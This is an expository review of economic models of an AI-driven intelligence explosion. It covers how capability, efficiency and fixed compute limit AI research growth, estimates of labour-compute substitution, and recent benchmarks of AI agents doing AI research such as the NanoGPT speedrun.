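*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the race to AI research. The standard Jones equation treats researchers as interchangeable units, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks, some of which AI can't do no matter how many copies are running.

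The model has a fixed staff of L human researchers and a fixed stock of inference compute. Two things improve as AI technology advances:

- *Capability*, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the word.
- *Efficiency* is the research output that one unit of inference compute produces on those tasks.

The supply of AI labour, X, equals efficiency times the stock of compute and is measured in units equivalent to one human researcher. Since the number of chips is fixed, X can grow only if efficiency improves.

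Both depend on a general level of technology, A, which follows the Jones equation. Unlike the measure of training efficiency used so far, A has no natural units. A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks, 1 − α, by μ%. If μ is 0.5, for example, each doubling of A lets AI do 29% of the tasks it could not do before. Tadepalli assumes η and μ are the same at every level of technology.

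### The ceiling on research

Suppose AI labour were unlimited. The automated tasks would then no longer hold anything back, and research output would depend only on the human-only tasks. Spreading L researchers evenly over them puts L/(1 − α) researchers on each. In the CES function, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ is negative when σ is below 1, so the terms for the automated tasks shrink to zero and leave

R = [(1 − α) × (L/(1 − α))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

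This ceiling has the same form as effective labour in the task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, which Tadepalli adapts. At 90% automation, the ceiling approaches 10 times L as σ approaches 0, entirely because people concentrate on the remaining tenth of the tasks. At σ = 0.5 it is 100 times L, because abundant output from the automated tasks can partly make up for scarce human work, which contributes another factor of 10. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, it is about 370 times L.

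These figures assume that researchers can move freely to whatever work remains. If they could not, the exponent would be σ/(1 − σ), as in Jones and Tonetti's static formula. With 90% automation and σ = 0.5, the ceiling would then be 10 times L instead of 100 times L. The true ceiling is probably between the two, since a laboratory may not be able to turn a programmer into a researcher with unusually good judgement about which ideas to pursue.

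A second limit applies whatever the value of σ. Research output cannot exceed L + X, the total supply of human and AI labour.

### Why each kind of progress fails alone

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to run the equivalent of 9,000 more, with σ = 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, the best division of labour yields as much research as 4,200 people working on all of them. Improving efficiency until AI labour is unlimited would raise this only to 5,900, because the other half of the tasks would still depend on the same 1,000 people.

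If efficiency stays fixed and capability improves instead, research output rises from 4,200 to 10,000 as the automated share of tasks rises from 50% to 90%. At 90%, all the labour is in full use, with equal amounts on every task. Teaching AI the last 10% of tasks would add nothing, because it would spread the same 9,000 units of AI labour over more work. People would go back to tasks that AI can also do, to keep those tasks from running short of labour.

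Capability gains stop helping once the automated share passes X/(L + X). A laboratory with little compute reaches that point at a lower share. If it could run the equivalent of only 1,000 AI researchers, capability gains would stop helping at 50% automation, and output would stay at 2,000.

Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they are the only way to run more AI researchers on the same chips. Without these gains, the number of AI researchers is fixed, and growth fades when β is positive.

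### The two conditions

In the Jones equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ / A^β, so growth keeps accelerating only if R^λ rises faster than A^β.

If AI labour is the limit, R eventually rises in proportion to A^η, and the growth rate of A rises only if λη > β. If human-only tasks are the limit, R follows the ceiling. A 1% rise in A shrinks the human-only share by μ% and so lifts the ceiling by μ/(1 − σ)%, and growth accelerates only if λμ > (1 − σ)β. Tadepalli writes these as two returns, which must both exceed 1:

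efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

The smaller return determines the outcome. If it is above 1, growth accelerates and A becomes infinite in finite time. If it is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate, and if it is below 1, growth fades. A return above 1 on one side can't make up for a return below 1 on the other, unlike in the models with σ = 1, where the contributions of different feedback loops add up. As in those models, the infinite result does not account for generation times.

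For example, let σ = 0.61, λ = β = 1 and η = 1.2. The efficiency return is 1.2, which meets its condition. With μ = 0.3, the capability return is 0.3/0.39 = 0.77, so growth eventually fades. With μ = 0.5, it is 0.5/0.39 = 1.28, so both conditions hold. Doubling A automates 19% of the remaining human tasks in the first case and 29% in the second.

The table shows both cases and a third where capability improves quickly but η is only 0.8. AI labour starts equal to the human staff, and A starts at 1, where AI can't yet do any of the tasks. Growth rates are relative to the start.

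| Level of A | Growth of A: η = 1.2, μ = 0.3 | Growth of A: η = 0.8, μ = 0.5 | Growth of A: η = 1.2, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 1.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 3.02 |

In the first case, AI can do 94% of the tasks by the time A reaches 10,000, but progress has slowed to about a ninth of its initial rate. High automation therefore doesn't by itself mean that progress will accelerate.

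The last column shows that slowing growth isn't a reliable sign that bottlenecks will hold, either. Both conditions are met, but growth falls by about 9% at first and regains its starting rate only after A has risen about thirtyfold, when AI can do some 82% of the tasks. Tadepalli's conditions describe long-run growth, when A is very large, and the path there depends on the starting levels of AI labour and the automated share. Slides on the older task model from the Hoover Institution (2025) similarly note that its steady-growth result holds only as the automated share approaches 1, so its relevance to modern economies is unclear.

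The answer also depends on σ, which appears only in the capability condition. With λ = β = 1, μ has to exceed 1 − σ, which is 0.39 at σ = 0.61 and 0.17 at σ = 0.83, and approaches 1 as σ approaches 0. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation across the economy, and says that nobody has estimated σ for AI labour and human researchers. At σ = 0.5, which Korinek and Suh use for the economy, the μ of 0.5 in the successful example would only equal the threshold.

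The assumption that people can switch tasks matters just as much. If displaced researchers contributed nothing to the remaining work, the capability return in that example would fall from 1.28 to 0.78 and growth would fade, even if AI could do the same number of tasks and learned new ones at the same speed.

### How fast is fast enough

Davidson and colleagues find that when tasks are complements, bottlenecks do not overturn their explosive-growth result if task automation advances fast enough. A natural test of "fast enough" is whether automation can keep AI's weight in research constant, as it is when σ is 1.

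Tadepalli's equations make this test exact. AI's share of the value of research depends on two ratios: automated tasks to human-only tasks, α/(1 − α), and AI labour to human labour, X/L. Automating more tasks raises AI's share, while adding AI labour lowers it because each unit becomes less valuable. The two effects cancel when α/(1 − α) grows at (1 − σ) times the rate of X/L. At σ = 0.61, once AI does most tasks, the human-only share of tasks must fall by about 24% each time AI labour doubles to keep AI's share of the value from falling. As long as automation is at least this fast, the bottleneck doesn't tighten.

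This is enough to preserve the σ = 1 logic, but Tadepalli's capability condition is easier to meet. With η = 1.2, AI's weight stays constant in the long run only if μ is at least 0.47, whereas progress accelerates if μ is above 0.39. At μ = 0.42 the capability return is 1.08, so growth still explodes, even though the human-only tasks come to account for nearly all the value of research. People are then a severe bottleneck, in that more AI labour would hardly help. Progress accelerates anyway because each advance in technology lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises the ceiling quickly enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

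Tadepalli's model also holds compute constant, on the grounds that new chips would probably arrive too slowly to contribute to a software-driven explosion, whereas in the model of Davidson and colleagues, higher output pays for more research and more chips. The extra chips can relax the efficiency condition, because AI labour no longer depends on efficiency alone. If η were 0.8 and each 1% rise in A also led to 0.3% more inference compute, AI labour would rise by 1.1%, enough to meet the condition. Extra chips would help much less with the capability condition unless they also helped AI learn new tasks.

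In both conditions, "fast" means fast relative to other technological progress, so a constant yearly pace of automation is not enough for an explosion. Suppose AI took over 29% of the remaining human tasks every year, whatever the level of A. At σ = 0.61, the ceiling on research would rise about 2.4-fold a year, and with λ = β = 1, A could grow at most at the same rate in the long run. Progress would be extremely rapid but steady. In Tadepalli's model, growth can accelerate because each round of progress also brings forward the next round of automation, so the yearly rate of automation keeps rising.

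### What sets the speed of automation

Tadepalli's formula for the automated share, α = 1 − A^(−μ), amounts to an assumption about how hard the remaining tasks are. If AI can do every task up to some level of difficulty that rises with A, the formula follows when difficulty has a Pareto distribution, the kind of long-tailed curve economists use for large incomes. Some harder tasks are then always left, but each doubling of the level AI can reach automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks.

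Korinek and Suh use this distribution for their business-as-usual scenario. For their scenarios with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do everything people can), they assume that the difficulty of human work has an upper bound, because human brains are limited. Under that assumption, AI can do even the hardest task after a finite time. The choice between these distributions is hard to test with data on the tasks AI can do now, because the two may look alike until AI gets near the bound.

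The level AI can reach might also rise more slowly than A suggests, for instance if it depends on data that only practice can generate. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which people doing a task produce the data that train machines to do it. If the stock of capital is fixed and data from one task don't help with others, automation can be fast at first, but the share of tasks left to people eventually falls only as a power of time, much more slowly than the constant yearly percentage decline in most task models.

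If the same pattern held in AI research, it would rule out an explosion in Tadepalli's model. If the human-only share fell in inverse proportion to time and σ were 0.5, the ceiling on research would rise with the square of time, growing by about 20% a year after ten years and 10% a year after twenty. Farboodi and colleagues attribute the long tail of human tasks partly to cost. Machines could do many of these tasks, but using people remains more efficient while compute is expensive and machines are not very productive at them.

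Their model also gives a reason for optimism about bottlenecks. When tasks are strong complements, the economy has to keep performing even the ones that machines do badly, and so it keeps collecting data on them. Complementarity therefore helps remove bottlenecks, although it also makes them limit output more. When tasks substitute easily, capital can concentrate where data are already plentiful, and automation may never reach the other tasks. Farboodi and colleagues find that even when tasks are complements, companies put too little capital into data-poor tasks, because each company ignores the benefit of its data to everyone else.

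Two changes to the model speed up automation. If data from one task helps with related tasks, and chains of such links connect the whole economy, machines eventually take over almost everything, whatever the value of σ. This can still take a long time if little data flows from a densely connected core of tasks to the rest. And if the economy can build more capital, growth becomes explosive in finite time even when tasks are strong complements. The slow decline in human tasks is therefore a result for an economy with fixed capital. It applies most directly to Tadepalli's case, where compute is also fixed, though AI laboratories can generate training data deliberately instead of waiting for it to accumulate as a by-product.

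### What Tadepalli's model leaves out

Cunningham and colleagues are wary of specifying how people, AI and compute combine in research, because that depends on how much greater intelligence helps and how AI systems differ from people, and they think both are poorly understood. They would rather measure directly how much research speeds up when capabilities improve. This needs fewer assumptions, but measuring today's feedback can't by itself show whether a shortage of human labour will weaken that feedback later. Tadepalli's equations can show this if the tasks are complements and η and μ stay roughly constant.

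In the model, AI never does all the tasks, and full automation could matter more than any of the progress before it. In the first column of the table, people do only 6% of the tasks when A reaches 10,000. If AI could do those as well, research output would jump about 59-fold. The capability condition would then no longer apply. Continued acceleration would depend only on the efficiency return, as in models that assume full automation from the start, and Tadepalli's data suggest that the efficiency condition is the harder of the two to meet. Tadepalli notes that some experts expect AI research to be close to fully automated within a few years, and says that case would need a different model.

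Tadepalli also models quality restrictively, treating better work on a task as equivalent to the same work done with fewer resources. AI that chose research directions better than any person would therefore count only as more efficient at that one task. This repeats, within a single task, the assumption that enough students can replace Alec Radford. Better judgement could also reduce the work needed on every other task, including those that only people can do. If good choices of direction halved the human work behind each discovery, the ceiling would in effect double without any further automation. The model could therefore miss an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is central to some other forecasts.

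Omitting experimental compute has the opposite effect. In the model, all compute goes to running AI researchers and none to testing their ideas, however many they have.

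## Does a fixed stock of computing power limit the gains?

Tadepalli warns that research may depend heavily on experimental compute. A fixed number of chips could limit progress in two ways, either of which could occur without the other. Better algorithms might bring little benefit without larger training runs, and extra AI researchers might achieve little without more chips to test their ideas on.

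### Gains that grow with the training run

In the simplest models, capability depends on A × T, so an improvement saves the same factor of compute in every training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in the November 2025 version of their paper. Its figures differ slightly from those in a later revision.

Their tests of single innovations used a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest efficiency gains, a factor of 1.87 each, came from a better optimiser and from a change to normalisation, the step that keeps values inside the network in a workable range. A newer way to encode word order gave a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies) gave 1.17. Different learning-rate schedules, which set the size of each adjustment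 during training, changed efficiency by less than 5%.

Gains this small could not account for the 22,000-fold improvement that Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained networks of eight sizes and compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 11.2 million. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy target score, and 26 times as much to reach a harder one. A transformer with four newer design changes undone also lagged behind the modern one, but by about the same factor at every size.

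A second change also mattered more in large runs. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to enlarge their models faster than their training data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in proportion, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the published formulas how much compute the older advice wasted, and found that in large runs the waste grows with the size of the run.

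They then extended the fitted trends to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as typical of the largest models in 2023.

| Change | Factor of compute saved | Doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 725 | 9.5 |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Changes that save the same factor at any size | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total for 2012–2023 | about 6,930 | 12.8 |

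All but a factor of about 2.6 of the gain therefore depends on scale, and the switch to transformers accounts for most of the total gain. Even the 2.6 includes a factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies, for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token. In a run of 10^18 operations, the same innovations would have reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only about 20.

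Cunningham and colleagues write that this work shows "conclusively" that A × T is the wrong model. The widening gap is direct evidence of this for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol found the same pattern. The factor of 725 is much less certain. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 operations, so the estimate extrapolates across a more than 60,000-fold increase in compute. Small choices can also matter a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, one LSTM's prediction error fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They accept that more thorough tuning might make LSTMs scale better.

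If gains depend on scale, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline algorithm. Suppose a developer keeps training the same modern transformer but uses 4.2 times as much compute each year, the historical trend. The developer's efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs without any new invention, but it does not rise relative to earlier transformers. These growth rates imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM becomes 2.2 times as large with each tenfold increase in compute.

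Past growth in A may overstate what automated researchers could do with a fixed stock of compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that estimates of the return to research come from years when compute was growing fast, and may count gains that compute made possible as software gains. If some of the growth in A came automatically with bigger runs, the same research effort would produce less growth once compute stopped rising.

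### When better algorithms stop helping

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T.

While A is below T, this is the usual A × T. Once A exceeds T, increasing A further has no effect until training compute catches up. The table shows capability for two amounts of training compute.

| A | C when T = 10 | C when T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
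| 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 20 | 100 | 400 |
| 100 | 100 | 400 |

With T fixed at 10, doubling A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but a further tenfold increase in A adds nothing. Pass-through from A to C falls from 1 to 0, and any acceleration in capabilities stops. If T later doubles to 20 and A is already 20 or more, capability quadruples. Automated researchers could therefore accumulate algorithms that raise capability only when new chips arrive.

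The LSTM results suggest that transformers save more compute in larger runs, but a laboratory limited to 10^22 operations could still have gained almost the full 725-fold advantage by switching. A fixed limit would only have stopped the advantage from growing further. Compute would block progress as it does in the extreme example only if the next improvements worked solely in runs larger than the laboratory could carry out, and measurements of past improvements can't show whether that will be the case.

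Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that research may have favoured large runs because compute was growing. Developers had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than they would soon have, and could not have tested them. If compute stopped growing, or if a company told an AI system to improve itself with a fixed number of chips, researchers could look for algorithms that make better use of smaller runs. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent.

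The evidence that research could change direction in this way is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from Gundlach's team that efficiency rose about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At those rates, efficiency doubles every 21 months at small scale and every nine months at the frontier. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun progressed far faster on a fixed number of chips, but much of their gain came from imported ideas, some of which may have come from research with much more compute. Researchers also commonly try ideas on small models first, so they have had good opportunities to notice methods that work well there. Redirecting research would probably help, but researchers may have neglected small-scale gains less than the argument implies.

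### Estimating how well labour replaces compute

Scale dependence also increases the computing power that research requires. Gundlach's team warns that an important idea may seem only slightly helpful, or even harmful, in a small test. At 10^15 operations, the transformer's advantage was only about sixfold. If researchers can recognise the best ideas only in large experiments, a laboratory with millions of AI researchers and no additional chips might be unable to tell which of their ideas work.

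How serious this is depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider AI that can fully replace human researchers while the stock of compute stays fixed. Better algorithms allow more copies to run, so research labour grows with A. They combine labour and experimental compute in a CES function and find three cases:

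- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when the return to research, r, is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight in research must be above 1. With a weight of one-third, r would have to exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, compute puts a ceiling on research input. Acceleration then requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as A rises.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last case fairly implausible because, with a negative β, even a fixed team of human researchers would produce an explosion.

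To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and chips for a given amount of research. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company should then use σ% more of it per worker. This gives the equation

log(E/L) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute),

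where E is experimental compute and L is the number of staff. With 27 observations and a separate constant for each company, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data.

Their alternative model assumes that experiments have to grow with the largest models. What matters is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to E/T. Each such experiment costs the price of compute times T, so the equation becomes

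log(E/L) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × log T.

The estimate of σ now falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data uncertainty. The model rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements. With the larger error, a 95% interval would run from about −0.9 to 0.7. Even taken at face value, the estimate is consistent with both perfect complements and the moderate complementarity that economists find in manufacturing.

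The second result has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experimental compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. E/T is therefore always one-third, and the data contain no variation in the number of near-frontier experiments. Since log E is log T minus a constant, training compute appears on both sides of the equation. After it cancels, the estimate of −0.10 depends only on how staff numbers varied with prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the one-third assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

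The baseline estimate has problems too. Companies made their training runs larger while compute was getting cheaper, and the regression attributes the increase to the price. But companies also built larger models because those models worked better and investors provided more money, so 2.58 may be too high. The assumed ratio between experiment and training compute is also doubtful, since a later estimate put OpenAI's experiments in 2024 at about nine times the compute of its final training runs. An error in this ratio would change σ only if the error varied over time.

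Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. That seems right, and the near-zero estimate in particular is hardly evidence about experiments at all.

### How high the ceiling might be

There is no good estimate of σ for AI research, so sceptics have borrowed values from other industries. One study of US manufacturing found a value of about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out what such values would imply for the speed of AI progress with fixed compute. The table extends that calculation. Labour and compute have equal weights in every column except the last.

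| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour | Unlimited labour, compute's weight two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit | no limit |

At σ = 0.71, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. Forethought finds such a low ceiling hard to believe, because these researchers could improve every part of the software, design much better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. It considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so it estimates that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

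This conclusion relies on the equal weights. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for between 59% and 75% of research spending at leading companies. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, that share is also compute's weight. With a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to 7.6, below the level that Forethought considers plausible. The calculation alone doesn't show whether σ must be even closer to 1 or intuitions about the ceiling are too optimistic.

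A high weight on compute matters even when there is no ceiling. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) initially treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic research. In that model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In a version with σ = 1 that adds human researchers, halving compute growth still reduces time horizon growth by about 45%.

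Forethought has several other reasons to expect a σ close to 1. Most economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because people eventually invent methods that suit the inputs they have. That adjustment takes years in a factory, but Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might manage it in days or weeks. Both points are good reasons to distrust the economic estimates here, though the second depends on a suitable method existing, and finding it might take experiments.

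The estimates also measure the effect of *more* workers, not better ones. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median answer was six times. Current teams already include some of the best people, so the gain from today's level would be smaller. The answer still fits poorly with a ceiling of 2 or 3, but it is based on only eight people's guesses.

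Forethought's final argument is that AI research has many routes, including small experiments, better supporting software and data generated by AI systems, so compute blocks an explosion only if it blocks all of them. This is a reason to use the σ of the most promising route instead of an average, as long as that route can keep producing large gains.

Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. It expects compute to matter little at first and more after several orders of magnitude. But in the table, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress 10-fold at σ = 0.83 and 32-fold at σ = 1, so the value of σ already makes a large difference fairly early.

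### The number and size of experiments

Perhaps the most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power researchers need for each experiment. If A doubles, a laboratory can train twice as many test models of a given capability and run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Labour and experiments both grow in proportion to A, so research input does too, whatever the value of σ. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1.

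This reply fails if experiments have to use models nearly as capable as the laboratory's best. Better algorithms make the best models more capable, so researchers would need to test ideas on more capable models too. An experiment that used 1% of the compute of the largest training run would still use 1% afterwards. The number of such experiments depends on E/T, which stays constant if the number of chips does. A laboratory could avoid this for a while by keeping its models equally capable and concentrating on reducing the compute they need, but that would delay more capable models.

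Spending data help to separate these two versions of the bottleneck. If labour and raw compute were strong complements, companies should have spent a falling share of their budgets on compute as chips became cheaper. At σ = 0.71, if compute started at two-thirds of the budget and its price fell 100-fold relative to wages, its share should fall to about 35%. But leading companies still spend most of their research budgets on compute. Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ, 2.58, reflects the same fact, since a σ above 1 means compute's share rises as its price falls.

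The argument works well against a low σ for raw compute, but not against a low σ for near-frontier experiments, which have become more expensive because training runs have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. If labour and these experiments are complements, companies should spend a growing share of their budgets on compute just to avoid running out of experiments. High spending on compute is therefore compatible with a serious bottleneck.

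Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed, as it should have if this version were right. The fall in experiments looks plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the total stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of full-size runs that the world's chips could support falls by about a quarter each year, though the trend at a single leading company may differ.

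The claim that progress did not slow is weaker, because it relies on measures of A that include the automatic gains from larger runs. If Gundlach's team is right, measured efficiency could have kept rising at the old rate even while researchers found fewer useful ideas. Growth in the number of researchers could also have made up for fewer large experiments, unless σ was very close to zero.

Much therefore depends on how small an experiment can be and still predict results at full size. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a factor x, so that the number of useful experiments is x × E/T. If researchers can learn as much from a run one-thousandth the size of the largest as from the largest itself, x is 1,000. A constant x does not affect whether growth explodes. But if more capable AI can learn more from each unit of compute, x rises with A, which has the same effect as adding chips.

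Suppose a 1% rise in A raises x by ξ%. Progress then accelerates if λξ is greater than β, or equivalently if rξ is above 1, even when σ is below 1 and labour is unlimited. With r = 1.2, ξ would have to exceed 0.83. The acceleration would end if researchers could learn nothing about large models from experiments below some size.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that further theory and messy historical data will add little, and propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill also propose isolating the contribution of better data, since an explosion might be less likely if most past progress came from data.

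Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, which is that companies chose their own mix of people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well, or using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

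It would be hard to measure σ with the survey, because doubling one input has almost the same effect at σ = 0.5 as at σ = 1. A trial with much larger differences would be more informative. With a thousand times the labour, the predicted gain is a factor of 2 at σ = 0.5 and 32 at σ = 1. Such a trial is affordable with AI agents but never could be with human researchers.

No trial with randomly assigned compute budgets seems to have appeared by December 2026. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest, with a benchmark that measures how much researchers can learn from a fixed amount of compute. Each AI model proposes experiments on eight research tasks, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. The budget is 40 hours on a single H100, an NVIDIA AI chip. If a model needs half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score, its compute multiplier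 is 2.

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In another test, thinking more about each experiment raised compute efficiency by an estimated factor of 1.38, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain.

These results support the view that better judgement can replace some experimental compute, which amounts to a rising x. They don't show how much compute it can replace. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback, gave everyone the same budget and did not test whether the findings carried over to large models. The models have become much quicker at matching experts, but their final scores relative to the experts, ignoring how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

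*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) changed the hardware instead. It reran an AI agent on eight research topics, three times each, using eight H100s in place of weaker chips. The average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper concludes that poor experiment design was the limit, not compute. This doesn't show that labour can replace compute, because extra chips would also add nothing if the two were strong complements and good judgement was the scarce one. To test for a compute bottleneck, researchers would have to hold the chips fixed and improve the agents.

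Gundlach's team did not run its own experiments on data but cites a 2024 comparison by Jeffrey Li and colleagues. Li's team reported a tenfold gain in training efficiency for its best dataset, though most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. The tenfold gain is larger than the gain from any single part that Gundlach's team swapped in its small transformer, but far smaller than the 725-fold gain Gundlach's team attributes to replacing LSTMs.

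The scaling test is the hardest to carry out. The runs that compared LSTMs with transformers are a small version of it, but the largest models of 2023 were tens of thousands of times larger than any in those runs. Ho and Whitfill point out that checking whether an idea works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, and only a few companies have that much.

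## Does AI speed up the parts that lag?

Ideas that can only be tested in a frontier training run are expensive to check, so Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where testing is cheap. They predict larger gains in inference code and elicitation (getting more out of a finished model through prompts and supporting software) than in architecture, where testing costs more. They reason from first principles, and say researchers still need to document the actual pattern.

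If they are right, some components will improve quickly and others will lag. Whether overall progress speeds up only temporarily or keeps accelerating then depends on how much AI also helps the lagging components, since two components can together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

The distinction between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones also depends on how easily results can be checked. Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration might extend to many tasks with easily verified results, including much of mathematics and programming, and might eventually spread to other work. There could be a similar division within AI research itself, if a model that excels at tuning code is poor at choosing which architecture to try next.

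### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026, METR measured how far AI agents could get on their own in the NanoGPT speedrun, where results are easy to check. It compared them with human researchers by their *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people for the same money only below that budget.

METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain. The six records that two leading entrants described in detail had taken about 142 hours, much of it spent on ideas that failed. An AI judge estimated fewer hours from the code, so METR scaled its estimates up to match the entrants' accounts.

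Six AI models then tried to beat record 78, which dates from March 2026 and stands at 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared in the reruns. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the largest gain, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

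The newer models kept finding improvements as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget added only about as much as the last. By METR's estimate, people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000. The horizons depend heavily on that estimate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
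| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Chip time made up 70–90% of the cost of most of their runs, while the human figure covers labour alone. But the two entrants spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips to set 25 records between them. The agents relied much more on trial and error, which is affordable when a full training run takes less than two minutes. An agent couldn't afford to try hundreds of variants on a frontier model, where, as METR points out, the effect of a new training algorithm may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on compute.

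The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to merge. These accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer most liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds data to the chips, which the model found by studying how long each training step took. Opus 4.8 usefully gave more of the training schedule to the final stage, when the network reads longer passages. The maintainer rejected some other changes as brittle, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target score.

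Most of the agents' work, though, was "fiddling with knobs", in the maintainer's words. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely new combinations of a few settings. Human entrants more often changed the architecture or the system as a whole. One spent three days on about 30 ideas, most of which failed, and found a new form of attention that cut training time by 3.1%. The AI judge estimated that such original ideas take people about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as ideas they import from elsewhere.

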